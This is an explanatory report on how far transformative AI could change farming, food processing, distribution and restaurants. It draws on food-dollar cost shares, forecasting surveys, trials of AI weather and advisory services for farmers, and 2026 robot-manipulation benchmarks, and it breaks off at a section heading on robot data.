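# How Far Transformative AI Would Reach Farming, Food Distribution and Other Physical Industries

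## What transformative AI means and how the food system is organised

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This definition is based on the AI's effect, unlike that of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI able to do essentially all the cognitive work people do, including any job done remotely. Either could arrive without the other. If firms took decades to adopt an AGI, it would transform little in the meantime, while a collection of narrower systems in factories and trucks might transform a great deal.

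Food is a hard test for forecasts of sudden change because everybody needs it, and people do most of the work of growing, moving and cooking it by hand or with machines they drive. Food is also a large part of any economy. In the United States, agriculture, food and related industries contributed 5.5 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP) in 2023, and households spent 12.9 per cent of their budgets on food in 2024, according to *Ag and Food Sectors and the Economy*, from the US Department of Agriculture's Economic Research Service.

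### Three claims inside one forecast

A forecast that AI will transform an industry usually contains three claims: that AI can do a task, that firms use it for the task, and that output changes as a result. The earlier claims can be true without the later ones. For example, a model may predict tomorrow's demand for bread better than a supermarket manager does, but the chain still has to connect the model to its ordering system and use its forecasts to set orders, which may take years. Even then, shoppers get no more bread than before, though the store throws away fewer stale loaves.

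Whether AI can do a task depends heavily on whether it is a physical task, meaning one that requires moving, handling or altering material things on the spot. A fishmonger may gut a fish and set its price at the same stall, but only the gutting is a physical task.

Adoption takes time even when a machine works well. The diffusion lag is the time between a technology first working and being used almost everywhere it is useful. For milking robots, it lasts from when the first machine reliably milks a herd until nearly every dairy that would gain from one has one, including dairies whose current equipment has ten good years left.

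Even after a business adopts new technology, its output can stay flat because of a weak link, an essential task whose slow progress limits total output. Suppose a lettuce grower automates planting, cooling and packing but still needs crews to cut the heads by hand. The farm can sell only as many heads as the crews cut, however fast the packing line runs. Economists have built models of economic growth around the same idea.

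Farm output is also awkward to measure. People eat only so much, so when farms become more productive, food gets cheaper and farming shrinks as a share of the economy. US farms now produce about 0.8 per cent of GDP. Even very successful farm automation could therefore have only a small effect on GDP figures, and tonnes of food or hours of work are often better measures.

### What the forecasts say about physical work

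The most widely quoted dates for AGI concern the first of the three claims, and only for office work. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports when AI experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) expect a commercially available system to meet a strict test. In every primarily non-physical occupation, the system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the job's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of the equivalent human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert's date was 2050, with a one-in-four chance by 2039 and a three-in-four chance by 2065. The median superforecaster's date was 2047.

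That test does not cover butchers, fruit pickers or line cooks. Even if the panel is exactly right about 2050, a robot able to run a restaurant kitchen could come decades later, or sooner.

The panel may underestimate how fast AI is improving at software. Its experts expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete, with 80 per cent reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. A model had already reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May. The panel's forecasts for robots could still be right, or could expect progress too soon.

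Another question in the same survey, closer to transformative AI, used a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver that ranks technologies by their effect on society. Electricity, a "technology of the century", is at Level 8, agriculture at Level 9 and the rise of humans at Level 10. For AI in 2040, experts on average gave a 35 per cent chance to Level 8, 24 per cent to Level 9 and 11 per cent to Level 10. If a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution belongs at Level 9 or above, they gave it roughly a one in three chance by 2040. Their answers on AGI imply only about one in five by 2039 (80 per cent multiplied by 25 per cent). The two figures are not strictly comparable, since one is an average and the other combines medians, but some panellists seem to think AI could remake society before it can do every office job. Neither question covered the physical industries separately.

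Forecasters with much shorter timelines also tend to predict when AI will reach cognitive milestones. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two of the forecasters behind AI 2027, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress, moved their AGI dates later during 2025 and then earlier again in 2026, as *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) shows. Their group's original model was meant to predict the arrival of an "Automated Coder", which the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) describes as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. FutureSearch (2026), which compared a number of these forecasters, used a working definition of AGI that covers only "purely cognitive labor". Using these dates to predict driverless harvests therefore requires a further assumption about how soon physical work would follow.

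MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) explain that step in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought. Each year, the number of human researchers grows by about 4 per cent, while they estimate that the research effort of AI systems grows at least 25-fold. They feed research effort into a standard economic model in which ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates and researchers working in parallel partly duplicate one another. In this model, fitting a century of technological progress into ten years requires total research effort to rise about 600-fold. In their conservative scenario, where training runs stop growing, total research effort rises ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers.

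Research also needs laboratories, pilot plants and experiments that cannot be rushed. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by treating research as 70 per cent thinking and 30 per cent physical inputs, based on labour's share of research spending. If the physical inputs do not grow, thinking has to grow about 43 per cent faster to keep the same pace of progress, and they project easily enough growth for this. That result depends on a formula in which more thinking can always make up for less equipment. In a footnote they try a less favourable formula, in which additional researchers eventually add almost nothing because they are waiting for experiments. They grant that the case then "no longer seems clear", but still judge a century of progress in a decade more likely than not.

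The claim of a century's worth of progress is about the average across fields. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology could supply all of it even if medicine stood still, and by the same reasoning farming could stand still too. In their account, robots would turn better ideas into more goods. AI would learn to control the robots and mass production would make them cheap, eventually leading to an industrial explosion, a proposed period of very fast physical growth in which automated factories build more automated factories. They expect a relatively gradual start because people would have to help build the first capable machines. In 2025 they compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots to that of an extremely drunk person.

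The World Economic Forum's *The hardest advances in robotics are behind us* (2026) reports broad agreement among speakers at Davos that the core technical groundwork for robotics is largely complete. The speakers also said the full impact will come only when robots move from isolated industrial zones into the complexity of everyday life. That is a large reservation, and it fits the Stanford Emerging Technology Review's assessment that autonomous robots excel in predictable conditions but people keep the advantage elsewhere. How much AI could change food therefore depends on where in the food system the work takes place.

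### From seed to plate

The food supply chain begins with suppliers of seed, fertiliser, pesticides and machinery. Farms use these to grow crops and raise animals, mostly outdoors or in barns. Processors slaughter, mill, bake, can and freeze in factories. The food then goes by truck and through warehouses to wholesalers, and from there to shops, restaurants and canteens. The last step is cooking, and the figures below don't include cooking at home because it is unpaid.

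The United States has unusually detailed accounts of what each stage costs. In 1946 Congress told the Department of Agriculture to work out the cost of marketing farm products, and the department's economists now do so by dividing up the "food dollar", an average dollar that consumers spend on food produced in the country. According to the USDA Economic Research Service's *Food Dollar* (2026), farms received 11.8 cents of it in 2024, and the other 88.2 cents went to the stages after the farm. Farms paid 5.1 of their 11.8 cents to suppliers in other industries, which left 6.7 cents for farming itself. Restaurants and other food services added 38.6 cents, more than any other stage.

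Groceries have a different pattern, since the shopper does the cooking. Baker and Zachary (2026), in *A More Detailed Food Dollar*, break down the grocery dollar for 2023:

| Stage | Cents per grocery dollar | Of which wages and benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Seed, chemicals and other farm supplies | 4.8 | 1.8 |
| Crops | 4.6 | 1.0 |
| Livestock | 4.7 | 0.5 |
| Forestry, fishing and farm services | 1.3 | 0.7 |
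| Food processing | 26.6 | 13.3 |
| Transport and storage | 6.5 | 3.6 |
| Wholesale | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| Retail | 28.5 | 15.6 |
| Energy, finance, law, advertising and food services | 11.2 | 4.6 |

The last column roughly shows what robots could save. Wages in crops, livestock, fishing and farm services total 2.2 cents. If machines did all of that paid work for free and all the savings went to shoppers, a $100 grocery bill would fall by about $2. The wage figure understates the labour in farming, because national accounts treat self-employed farmers' earnings as business income, not wages. Even so, shops, at 15.6 cents, and food factories, at 13.3 cents, have far larger wage bills to cut.

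The farm's share depends on how much is done to the food after it leaves the farm. In the same year, farms received 28.4 cents of each dollar spent on fresh vegetables, but only 15.6 cents of each dollar spent on canned, frozen and dried fruit and vegetables. Processing accounted for almost none of the spending on fresh vegetables, but 28.4 cents of each dollar spent on the preserved produce.

Farms receive even less of what people spend on eating out. Americans spent $1.27 trillion on domestically produced food away from home in 2024, against $901 billion on food to eat at home. Farms received only 7.1 cents of each dollar spent away from home, while pay for food-service workers took 44.2 cents. Across all food, at home and out, that pay comes to 25.9 cents of every dollar, according to the USDA Economic Research Service's *Data Training Webinar* (2026). The staff of restaurants and other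 commercial kitchens therefore receive more than twice as much of the food dollar as farms, which must still pay for seed and fuel out of their share.

Food services accounted for 51.5 per cent of employment in the US food system in 2023, and wholesaling and retailing for 24.7 per cent, according to USDA Economic Research Service's *Most employees in the U.S. food system are linked to food services* (2026). Processing's share has stayed between 8.7 and 10 per cent since 2010, and crops and livestock each account for less than 5 per cent. Food and drink manufacturing employed 1.7 million people in 2021, about a third of them in meat and poultry plants.

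A broader count that includes related industries such as textiles comes to 22.1 million full- and part-time US jobs in 2022 (Kassel, 2023, *Agriculture and its related industries provide 10.4 percent of U.S. employment*). About 2.6 million of these were on farms, which is 1.2 per cent of all US jobs. The long fall in farm work has stopped, at least for employees. Wage and salary jobs in agriculture rose from 1.07 million in 2010 to 1.18 million in 2024 (USDA Economic Research Service, *Employment in U.S. agriculture grew 10 percent between 2010 and 2024*).

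Agriculture employs roughly a quarter of the world's workers and more than half of those in the poorest countries, by the International Labour Organization's estimates, which is far more than in the United States. Farming's share of food costs differs less. Yi and colleagues (2021) applied the food-dollar method to 61 middle- and high-income countries and found that farmers received on average 27 per cent of what consumers spent on food eaten at home. Most of the cost therefore tends to arise after the farm in other countries too, although the comparison largely leaves out poor countries, where many families eat what they grow. A machine that replaced field labour would take little off an American's food bill, but it could change how most people earn a living in a country where more than half the workforce farms.

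A stage's share of food costs can also be a poor guide to how essential it is. Farm supplies, excluding items such as fuel, account for only 3 cents of the American food dollar, yet a fertiliser shortage can reduce the harvest that every later stage depends on. The cost share shows how much cheaper food could become if machines took over a stage, but not how much food would be lost if that stage limited the others.

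It is hard to guess which stages of the food system will change early and which late, because the stages where AI could save the most money are not always the ones where it is easiest to use. Factories and warehouses have the predictable conditions that suit robots. Restaurants employ more people than any other part of the American food system, but their kitchens are cramped, orders change by the minute, and each site would need its own machines. In orchards, robots would also have to deal with the weather and avoid bruising the fruit.

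## What AI can do in food production without robots

Many physical jobs include a lot of work that isn't physical. The supervisor of a packing house books trucks, fills in food-safety records and decides which orders to pack first, and an AI could do all of that from a data centre. How far AI can change food production before robots improve depends on how much of the work is like this, and on how much more people get done when an AI plans their work.

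### Splitting physical jobs into tasks

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) argues that once AI can do people's cognitive work, it could soon run physical production too. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, has also estimated what kinds of task that would involve. Binder started from US accounts of what each industry buys from every other, replaced the workers in them with robots and computer chips, and worked out which occupations an economy devoted to building more machines would need. Binder then split these occupations, which are mostly in heavy industry, into tasks using O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what each occupation involves, and weighted each task by the number of people who do it.

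More than half of the work turned out to be either unnecessary in such an economy or possible to do remotely. The remote part is mostly routine data collection, paperwork and coordination. Operating machines such as cars and cranes, where a person only has to watch and work the controls, makes up 6 per cent. Another 8 per cent is perception, such as reading a gauge or checking whether a part is sound. The remaining 33 per cent needs movement and manual skill. These shares describe what each task requires and don't imply that today's AI can do the remote work.

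Food work probably has a less favourable mix of tasks for automation than the work in Binder's calculation, which leaves out nearly all pickers, butchers and cooks because an economy of machines would not need food. Half of the manual work it includes takes place in factories, where engineers can rearrange the building and the product to suit a machine. Outdoor work accounts for 32 per cent, and maintenance and repair for the other 18. Growers cannot rearrange a field as freely as engineers can a factory, and robots still handle soft, irregular things badly.

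The table shows the difficulty with eleven of the tasks that O*NET lists for crop labourers, sorted by what each one needs.

| What the task needs | Tasks of a crop labourer |
|---|---|
| No physical presence | Recording pesticide use, yields and costs; reporting on the crop to the farm manager; directing seasonal workers |
| Eyes | Identifying pests and weeds; grading produce |
| Control of a machine | Driving tractors and harvesters; running irrigation equipment |
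| Hands and movement | Picking fruit and vegetables; clearing ditches; loading trucks; repairing machinery |

Four of the eleven tasks need hands, which is close to Binder's 33 per cent. But a count of tasks doesn't measure how long each one takes. During the harvest, a picker may spend nine hours in ten picking, while the farmer's record-keeping may take a few minutes in the evening. An AI that did everything in the first three rows would save that picker very little work.

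The share of time that workers spend on handwork limits how much AI can raise output without robots. Binder argues that if people still had to handle one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because those freed from the other 19 could move to that task. By the same arithmetic, a business whose workers spend a third of their time on handwork could triple its output, while a harvest crew that spends nine-tenths of its time picking could raise its output by only about 11 per cent. Both figures assume that the freed workers can and will do the remaining work.

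### People working under AI direction

AI might also make manual work more productive. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, describes AI-directed human labour, in which AI plans and instructs while people do the physical work. Workers would wear sensors, such as a phone with a camera and microphone, and an AI would watch and advise each of them. It would also use the recordings to improve how the whole site operates, and would adjust many people's plans at once when something went wrong. Davidson and Hadshar expect this before fully automated factories because it requires advances only in AI's cognitive abilities, though regulation and people's ability to adapt could slow it down.

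One self-described rough research note estimates that AI could raise physical output about tenfold without robots. More productive workers would contribute a factor of 2, better-run organisations a factor of 3, and an inflow of people who had lost office jobs another factor of 2. The product is 12, which the note rounds to "about 10X". This estimate covers the physical economy as a whole, and each factor would apply differently on a farm or in a food warehouse.

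The factor of 2 for workers rests partly on studies in which the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. Instructions can close that gap only where the best workers produce more because they know better what to do. A new warehouse worker, for example, loses time looking for the right shelf. Many grocery warehouses already use software that directs workers to each item through a headset, so those firms have already had part of the gain. Fast strawberry pickers, however, owe their speed mostly to practice, stamina and quick hands. An AI could point out which berries are ripe, but it could not reduce the physical strain of picking them.

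Forethought's estimate that the top firms are about three times as productive as the average looks high. Across eight Danish manufacturing and service industries, firms near the top (the 90th percentile) were 3.27 times as productive as firms near the bottom (the 10th). If the spread is about even on both sides, a firm near the top is only about 1.8 times as productive as one in the middle. Using 1.8 instead of 3 reduces the overall gain from twelvefold to about sevenfold. The factors also overlap, because good firms tend to employ good workers. After allowing for differences between workers, the Danish ratio fell to 2.68.

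Some of the difference between the best farms and average ones comes from soil, water and climate, which better management cannot reproduce. A warehouse is closer to what Davidson and Hadshar have in mind, since most of its waste comes from poor scheduling, misplaced stock and trucks arriving at the same time.

The supply of extra workers depends on the country. US agriculture has only about 1.2 million wage and salary jobs, so a small fraction of the country's office workers could double the farm workforce, if they would take the jobs. Where more than half of all workers already farm, doubling the number is impossible. Extra workers also raise output only up to a point. Suppose a farm grows 100 tonnes of strawberries and loses 10 tonnes because it cannot find enough pickers. Doubling the crew saves at most those 10 tonnes, and any further gain would need more plants and land. A warehouse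 can use more extra workers before its aisles and loading docks are full.

Since people eat only so much, most of any tenfold gain in productivity would appear as fewer hours of work per tonne of food.

### What better information has done for farmers

Nobody has run a farm entirely under AI direction, but researchers have tested a milder version, in which farmers receive a forecast or advice and decide for themselves. One of the most informative trials took place in Telangana, in southern India, where the monsoon's arrival date determines what is worth planting. In *Long-Range Forecasts As Climate Adaptation*, Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2024) randomly divided 250 villages into three groups. One received a forecast of the monsoon's arrival, another was offered insurance, and the third received neither. The forecast used a statistical method, developed at the Potsdam Institute for Climate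 Impact Research, that predicts the date about 40 days ahead. Tests against the past fifty years suggest it is right about 73 per cent of the time, according to J-PAL's *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers’ in India*.

Farmers who learned that the rains would come later than they had expected cut the land they planted by 22 per cent. Those who learned that the rains would come earlier spent 34 per cent more on seed, fertiliser and other inputs, and were 16 percentage points more likely to plant a cash crop. Insured farmers also invested more, but showed no sign of changing which crops they grew.

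The effect on food output was much less encouraging. Farmers who received bad news planted less and grew less, and their farm profits fell by 0.28 standard deviations. They also halved their outstanding debts, and some moved into other business. Among farmers who received good news, Burlig and colleagues found suggestive signs of higher production but no clear gain in profits. The forecast helped people decide how much to invest in the season, which can be valuable to a poor household even if it doesn't increase the national harvest.

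Short-range forecasts can save inputs more directly. In a trial in Pakistan described in the Innovation Commission's *Weather Forecasts* (2025), farmers who received these forecasts were less likely to irrigate or apply pesticides when heavy rain was coming.

AI has made weather forecasts much cheaper to produce and tailor to a district. In 2025 India's agriculture ministry sent AI-based forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to about 38 million farmers in 13 states. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which combines two AI weather models, one from Google and one from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, with a statistical model of what a sensible farmer would already expect.

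The statistical model matters because a forecast is useful only if it improves on what farmers already know. In one region, the historical record gives a 9 per cent chance that the rains begin in the week after 26 June. If farmers can see on 26 June that the rains have not begun, the model puts that chance at 42 per cent. This is the original 9 per cent divided by the share of years in which the rains begin after 26 June, which is about 21 per cent. At longer ranges, the AI models on their own did not reliably beat this simple calculation, so the team did not send the models' raw output to farmers.

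The combined system improved on the statistical model by about 15 per cent one week ahead, as measured by the Brier score, which is based on the gap between forecast probabilities and what happened. The advantage shrank in longer-range forecasts but lasted to four weeks. In 2025 the system also correctly predicted an unusual pause in the monsoon's advance. In May 2026, India's weather office launched an AI monsoon model, as Mukherjee reported in *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model* (2026).

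The effect of the 38 million messages on harvests is harder to determine. PxD's *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India* describes a randomised comparison in the state of Odisha, run by the non-profit that helped deliver the forecasts. Farmers in 57 blocks (subdivisions of a district) received voice calls as well as text messages, while those in 61 other blocks received only the texts. Because both groups received the forecast, the comparison can measure what the calls add but not the value of the forecast itself.

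Aitken and colleagues also argue that one season's yields are the wrong test. A cautious farmer may respond to a forecast of a risky season by buying drought-tolerant seed that yields less in an average year, and be better off for it. This is a good argument about farmers' welfare, but whether AI will increase the food supply depends on how many tonnes farmers produce.

### Advice from chatbots

A chatbot can do more than a weather forecast, because a farmer can ask it questions and send it a photograph of a sick plant. Human advisers are scarce where most farmers live. *An Agronomist in Every Pocket* (Pethe, 2026) reports that India has about one public adviser for every 1,150 farmers and Kenya about one for every 5,000.

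The services are growing quickly. The World Bank's *Can AI give small scale producers the right advice?* reports that a chatbot from the non-profit Digital Green has reached 460,000 farmers and advisers in five countries. Another service, Virtual Agronomist, is credited with raising yields 1.6 times, but that figure comes from the programme, not a randomised trial. Farmers who choose to use a new service may be those who would have done well without it. Some of the demand has little to do with growing food. The Indian government's farm chatbot has resolved more than 8.2 million queries, which were about subsidy payments.

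Randomised trials of older digital services, such as text messages and recorded calls, had mixed results. An opinion article, Devex's *Customized digital advice can help farmers adapt and thrive*, counts more than 15 such trials in eight countries and cites a pooled analysis that found higher yields overall, though several early services had little effect. AI's main promise is to fit the advice to each farm. *Impacts of personalized picture-based crop advisories* (Ceballos, Chugh and Kramer, 2024) compares generic advice with advice based on pictures of the farmer's own crop in India and Kenya, and reports that personalising the advice did not significantly improve farming outcomes.

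Trials of the new chatbots began only recently:

- In Kenya, researchers are comparing 600 villages with and without access to Digital Green's Farmer.Chat over two seasons. The AEA RCT Registry's *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* lists yields and household income among the outcomes.
- In Ethiopia, Abate (2026), in *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia*, registered a trial in 317 villages. In some of them government advisers learn to use the chatbot, and in others they also encourage farmers to use it.
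- In northern Nigeria, a trial covers 240 maize-growing villages, but every farmer in it can use the AI tool, according to the AEA RCT Registry's *AI Advisory, Risk Communication, and Investment under Uncertainty*. It can therefore compare ways of presenting advice and risk, but not AI advice with none.

The Kenyan trial runs to the end of 2026 and the Nigerian one to the end of 2027, so good evidence on harvests is not available yet. Most evidence so far is about whether farmers like and understand the services. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (2026) reports a survey of more than 800 users, a third of whom did not find the information easy to understand. Farmers with less schooling had more trouble.

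A lack of money may be a bigger obstacle for farmers than a lack of understanding. Pethe imagines a Kenyan farmer whose app correctly identifies fall armyworm, a caterpillar that destroys maize, and recommends a spray she cannot afford. Better advice is most useful to farmers who can already buy inputs, borrow and sell a surplus. J-PAL's *LLM-Powered Digital Advisory Services for Agripreneurs and Smallholders* describes a pilot in Kenya that is meant to deal with part of this problem by having a chatbot coordinate farmers with local people who sell them services.

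Bad advice can also do damage that farmers cannot undo until the next season. In August 2026 TechRadar's *Farmer ends up killing 25 acres of his crops after trusting AI* reported that a farmer in Chuzhou, China, destroyed about ten hectares of sesame seedlings by following a chatbot's incorrect advice on weeds and pests without checking it. One case is not enough to estimate an error rate, and human advisers and pesticide dealers make mistakes too. But one AI may advise millions of farms, so a single fault could damage many fields in the same week.

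### AI use and dependence on software

Businesses in food and transport were slow to take up AI in its first years of wide use. In a large US Census Bureau survey of firms in early 2024, about 18 per cent of those in the information sector said they had used AI to produce goods or services, compared with 1.4 per cent in agriculture. Restaurants, hotels and transport firms were also below the national average of 5.4 per cent. The survey excludes farms that grow crops or raise animals, so "agriculture" here mostly means forestry, fishing and firms that provide services to farms.

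Conversations with chatbots had a similar pattern. The first Anthropic Economic Index, from February 2025, matched conversations with the company's model Claude to O*NET tasks. Computing and mathematical occupations accounted for 37 per cent of the conversations, and farming, fishing and forestry for 0.1 per cent. Both sets of figures are now old, given how fast AI has spread. They also miss AI that is built into other software. A grocer whose ordering system contains a forecasting model may not think of itself as using AI, and the model never appears in a chat log.

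Food distribution relied heavily on software well before chatbots arrived, and a cyberattack exposed this dependence in 2025. On 5 June, United Natural Foods, a large North American grocery wholesaler and the main supplier of Whole Foods Market, discovered intruders in its network and took systems offline. It still had its warehouses, trucks, staff and stock, but without its software it could not process and ship orders normally, and some shops had empty shelves. Restoring electronic ordering and invoicing took about three weeks.

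The company later estimated that the attack had cost it $350 million to $400 million in sales. It normally sells about $85 million of goods a day, so it lost four or five days' sales, or roughly a fifth of what it would have sold in three weeks. Staff kept much of the rest moving with manual workarounds.

A failure of ordering software can disrupt food distribution, but better software would not necessarily bring equally large gains. A wholesaler that loses its ordering system cannot tell which pallets to send where. But even if an AI forecast every shop's needs perfectly, people would still have to lift the same cases onto the trucks.

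## Why robots still find handling and outdoor work difficult

Computers were planning delivery routes decades before any robot could unload a mixed truck. Roboticists call this pattern Moravec's paradox. Machines quickly learn skills that people find hard, such as chess and arithmetic, but struggle with what any small child can do. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote in 1988 that computers could match adults on intelligence tests more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. He attributed this to evolution, because animals have had hundreds of millions of years to refine how they see, balance and grasp, while abstract reasoning is recent. People also use these older skills without thinking, so they underestimate how hard they are and cannot write down how they work.

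### A single grasp

To pick a ripe tomato half hidden behind a leaf, a robot arm with a camera and a two-fingered gripper has to see the fruit, plan a movement, make contact and correct any mistakes.

The robot must work out how far away the tomato is and guess the shape of the part behind the leaf. Outdoors, the same fruit looks a different colour at noon than at dusk, mud covers the lens or the skin, and full sun can swamp the infrared patterns that many depth cameras project. Looking from another angle helps. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model that OpenAI released in September 2026, on simulated two-armed robots. In one trial, a tube in one gripper blocked that arm's camera, so Astra moved the other arm's camera to get a clear view, as its instructions had recommended.

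Planning means finding a path to the tomato that doesn't snap the stem or knock off its neighbours. When Astra had to build a tower of blocks, it knocked the tower over while reaching for the next block. In *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026) designed tasks that had simple instructions but required exact alignment and turning while moving. Astra succeeded at 11.1 per cent of them. It often failed because it could identify where an object should end up but could not produce a movement that would get it there. No two tomato plants have the same layout, so the robot needs a new path every time, and wind can move the fruit while the robot is reaching for it.

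A robot's fingers must press hard enough for friction to hold a fruit, but not so hard that they bruise it. A 150-gram tomato weighs about 1.5 newtons. With two fingers and a friction coefficient of 0.5, each finger must press with at least 1.5 newtons. If dew or mud halves the friction, the required force doubles, and the robot cannot see this loss of friction from a distance. The Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*, explains that friction depends on microscopic features of a surface and that objects deform slightly as the fingers close. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

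If a tomato starts to slip, the robot has a fraction of a second to tighten its grip. The roboticist Rodney Brooks explains in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that human fingertips contain nerve endings that detect the faint vibration of an object beginning to slide. A robot that relies on cameras can detect the slip only after the fruit has visibly moved, and its own fingers may block the view. Zhou and colleagues found that Astra could use readings from touch sensors to correct its movements, but few robots have such sensors.

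If each of the four steps works 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the whole grasp works only about 81 per cent of the time.

### How robots learn to move

Engineers used to program each movement by hand, which works for welding identical car doors but not for handling tomatoes. The newer approach uses a robot foundation model, a large neural network that is trained on many robots and tasks and turns camera images and instructions into movements. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, traces the method to 2023, when Google researchers took a language model that could interpret images and trained it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations. The model produced numbers for the gripper's position and rotation instead of words. Its largest version could issue only one to three commands a second.

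The demonstrations usually come from teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot remotely. An operator might guide a pair of robot arms through folding a towel hundreds of times while a computer records the camera images and the position of every motor. The network then learns to imitate the operator by predicting, from each image and instruction, what the operator did next. A robot trained this way can rarely do better than its operator. It can also drift into situations that no demonstration covered, because a small mistake leads to an unfamiliar view, which leads to a larger mistake.

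Reinforcement learning can correct some of this. The robot attempts the task itself, and training makes the movements that led to success more likely. Physical Intelligence, an American company that develops these models, used the method in 2025 to make its robots work faster and succeed more often. In March 2026 the company published a version that improves performance on precise tasks with a few hours of practice data.

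The company's newest model, π0.7, combines a four-billion-parameter language model with a smaller network that generates the movements, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. Separating the two lets the network that moves the arm run faster than the language model that interprets the instruction.

Teleoperation limits what a robot can learn. Benjie Holson, a colleague of Brooks, points out that operators get no force feedback at the wrist and no sense of touch, and can do little more with the robot's fingers than open and close them. He estimates the resulting precision at one to three centimetres. That is precise enough for handling towels and T-shirts, which helps explain why so many demonstration videos feature laundry.

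### Results from 2026

The most useful results come from robots doing paid work. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a robot running Physical Intelligence's π0.6 model handled laundry at a cleaning business without help 92 per cent of the time, and that another packed 165 items an hour in a warehouse. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a more flexible successor that performed as well as models tuned for single tasks and got a new type of robot to fold laundry without any laundry data from that robot.

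Then a model that OpenAI had not built specifically for robots beat the specialists. Zhang and colleagues ran Astra on 42 simulated tasks from *RoboDojo* (2026), a benchmark that also has 18 tasks for real robots. Without any further training, Astra completed 22.5 per cent of its attempts, more than any of 40 dedicated robot models. The task-by-task results look like Moravec's paradox inside a single benchmark:

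| Simulated task | GPT-6 Astra, % success | Best dedicated model, % success |
|---|---|---|
| Arranging numbers to make the largest | 60.0 | 4.7 |
| Solving an equation | 40.0 | 0.0 |
| Sorting objects by a verbal description | 30.0 | 0.7 |
| Pouring liquid into a cup | 4.0 | 42.0 |
| Building a tower | 2.0 | 78.7 |
| Inserting tubes | 0.0 | 59.3 |

Astra did better than the dedicated models on tasks where the robot had to understand what to do, but worse where it had to move precisely. Combining the two kinds of model gives some of the strengths of each. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), Astra and an older Physical Intelligence model together completed 48 per cent of a subset of the RoboDojo tasks, using little more than half as much computation, measured in tokens, as Astra alone. By 1 December a dedicated model from the Chinese company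 Manifold AI had taken first place on the simulated tasks with 36 per cent, according to 环球网's *Manifold AI流形空间登顶RoboDojo主榜 物理AI加速走向产线* (2026).

Progress has also been fast on real robots, which are a harder test. Astra succeeded in 40 per cent of the real-world trials that Zhou and colleagues ran in October. It reliably picked up and placed simple objects, but it failed some tasks entirely and sometimes gripped objects unsafely. The robotics company XDOF then tested Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 16 two-armed tasks, with 30 attempts at each. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that average success rose from 19.6 to 41.2 per cent in two months. Success at picking up bread with tongs rose from 10 to 90 per cent. The new model also spread out a crumpled T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts. Cloth is difficult because its shape changes with every pull, so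 the robot has to keep working out where the corners are.

GPT-6.2 Astra still took an average of 10.1 seconds to choose each set of movements, down from 15. The arm cannot adjust while it waits, which would be a serious problem if it were holding a tomato that began to slip. One solution is to use the model beforehand to help write the robot's control programs. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Robot Programs Succeed in 221 of 240 Trials* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude did this for eight tasks. A two-armed robot then ran the programs without consulting the model and succeeded in 92 per cent of trials. This approach suits repetitive factory work better than work in a restaurant kitchen.

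Robots still can't do most ordinary kitchen work. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested language models in simulation on ten tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, including every attempt at fitting a part onto a moving cart, but all the models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts. 新浪科技's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026) reports that the latest Astra and Claude models both scored zero for manipulation on Robots' Last Exam, a new test based on real jobs such as making milk tea and coffee.

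Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines many such tests into one index. The leading system's odds of outscoring a fixed 2024 model doubled about every five months for two years, and since September 2026 they have doubled about every five weeks. On the hardest real-robot tasks in RoboDojo, the top language model finishes one in ten, at about 30 minutes and $115 of computing per completed task. If the recent pace lasts another year, Playground projects that the top model will finish nine in ten, at about three minutes and $12 each. At the slower pace of doubling every five months, it would finish about a quarter.

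The projected savings come entirely from fewer failures, since each attempt would take as long and cost as much as it does now. A worker paid $30 an hour costs $1.50 for three minutes, so even under the fast projection the robot would cost about eight times as much unless computing also gets cheaper, which it probably will. Three months is also a short period from which to forecast a year.

### The shortage of robot data

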